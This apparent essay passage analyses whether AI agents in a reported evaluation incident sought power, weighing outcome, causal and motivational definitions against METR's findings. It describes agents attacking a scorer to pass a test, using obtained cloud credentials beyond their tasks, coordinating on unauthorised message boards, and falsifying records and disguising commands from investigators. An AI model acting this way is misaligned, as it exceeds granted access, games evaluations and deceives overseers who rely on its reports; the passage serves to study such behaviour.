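| Outcome | Yes, because the access would help with many goals besides passing the test |
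| Causal | Probably, if the usefulness of such access in training helped to produce the behaviour |
| Motivational, with power as a means | Yes, if access to other people's systems counts as power |
| Motivational, with power as an end | Mostly no, if the agents' stated reasons were their real ones |

METR's finding about motive therefore doesn't rule out that the agents sought power. They wanted access so they could learn about the scorer, just as the coffee robot wants to stay on so it can fetch coffee. The attack also fits Carlsmith's "active efforts" better than an accident would, because the agents knew it was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway.

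The motive does matter for prevention. If METR is right, fully explaining the scorer to the agents at the start would have removed most of their reason to attack. OpenAI could check this by rerunning the tests with the scorer explained, in a properly sealed environment. Agents that still tried to break out would have some other reason. METR's paraphrase of one agent's reasoning suggests that a few might. The agent had obtained credentials for a cloud computing service, noted that no other agent had asked it to hold off, and seemed to conclude that it was free to find out what the credentials gave access to.

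Some agents ended their own runs early so that the others could learn what the scorer did. One with a large budget left hesitated, but gave in after other agents urged it to go ahead. It gave up nearly all its own POWER by ending its run, so this counts as power-seeking only if the evaluator scores the agents as a group. That seems right here because they cooperated so closely.

The evidence about motive has limits. The agents tried to falsify records of their own work, and METR found that they had disguised some commands in about 7% of the transcripts. But these were small trials, and Greenblatt says the investigators saw no successful edits to the original transcripts and that agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. The investigators also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. An agent's written reasoning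 may also omit part of what drove its behaviour.

How the behaviour arose is even less certain. Greenblatt notes that, according to an OpenAI presentation, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. If this cooperation earned them higher scores, training would have reinforced it, and the attack would count as power-seeking under a causal definition, whatever the agents wrote about their reasons in July. METR's investigation didn't cover the earlier training runs, so its report doesn't settle the question.
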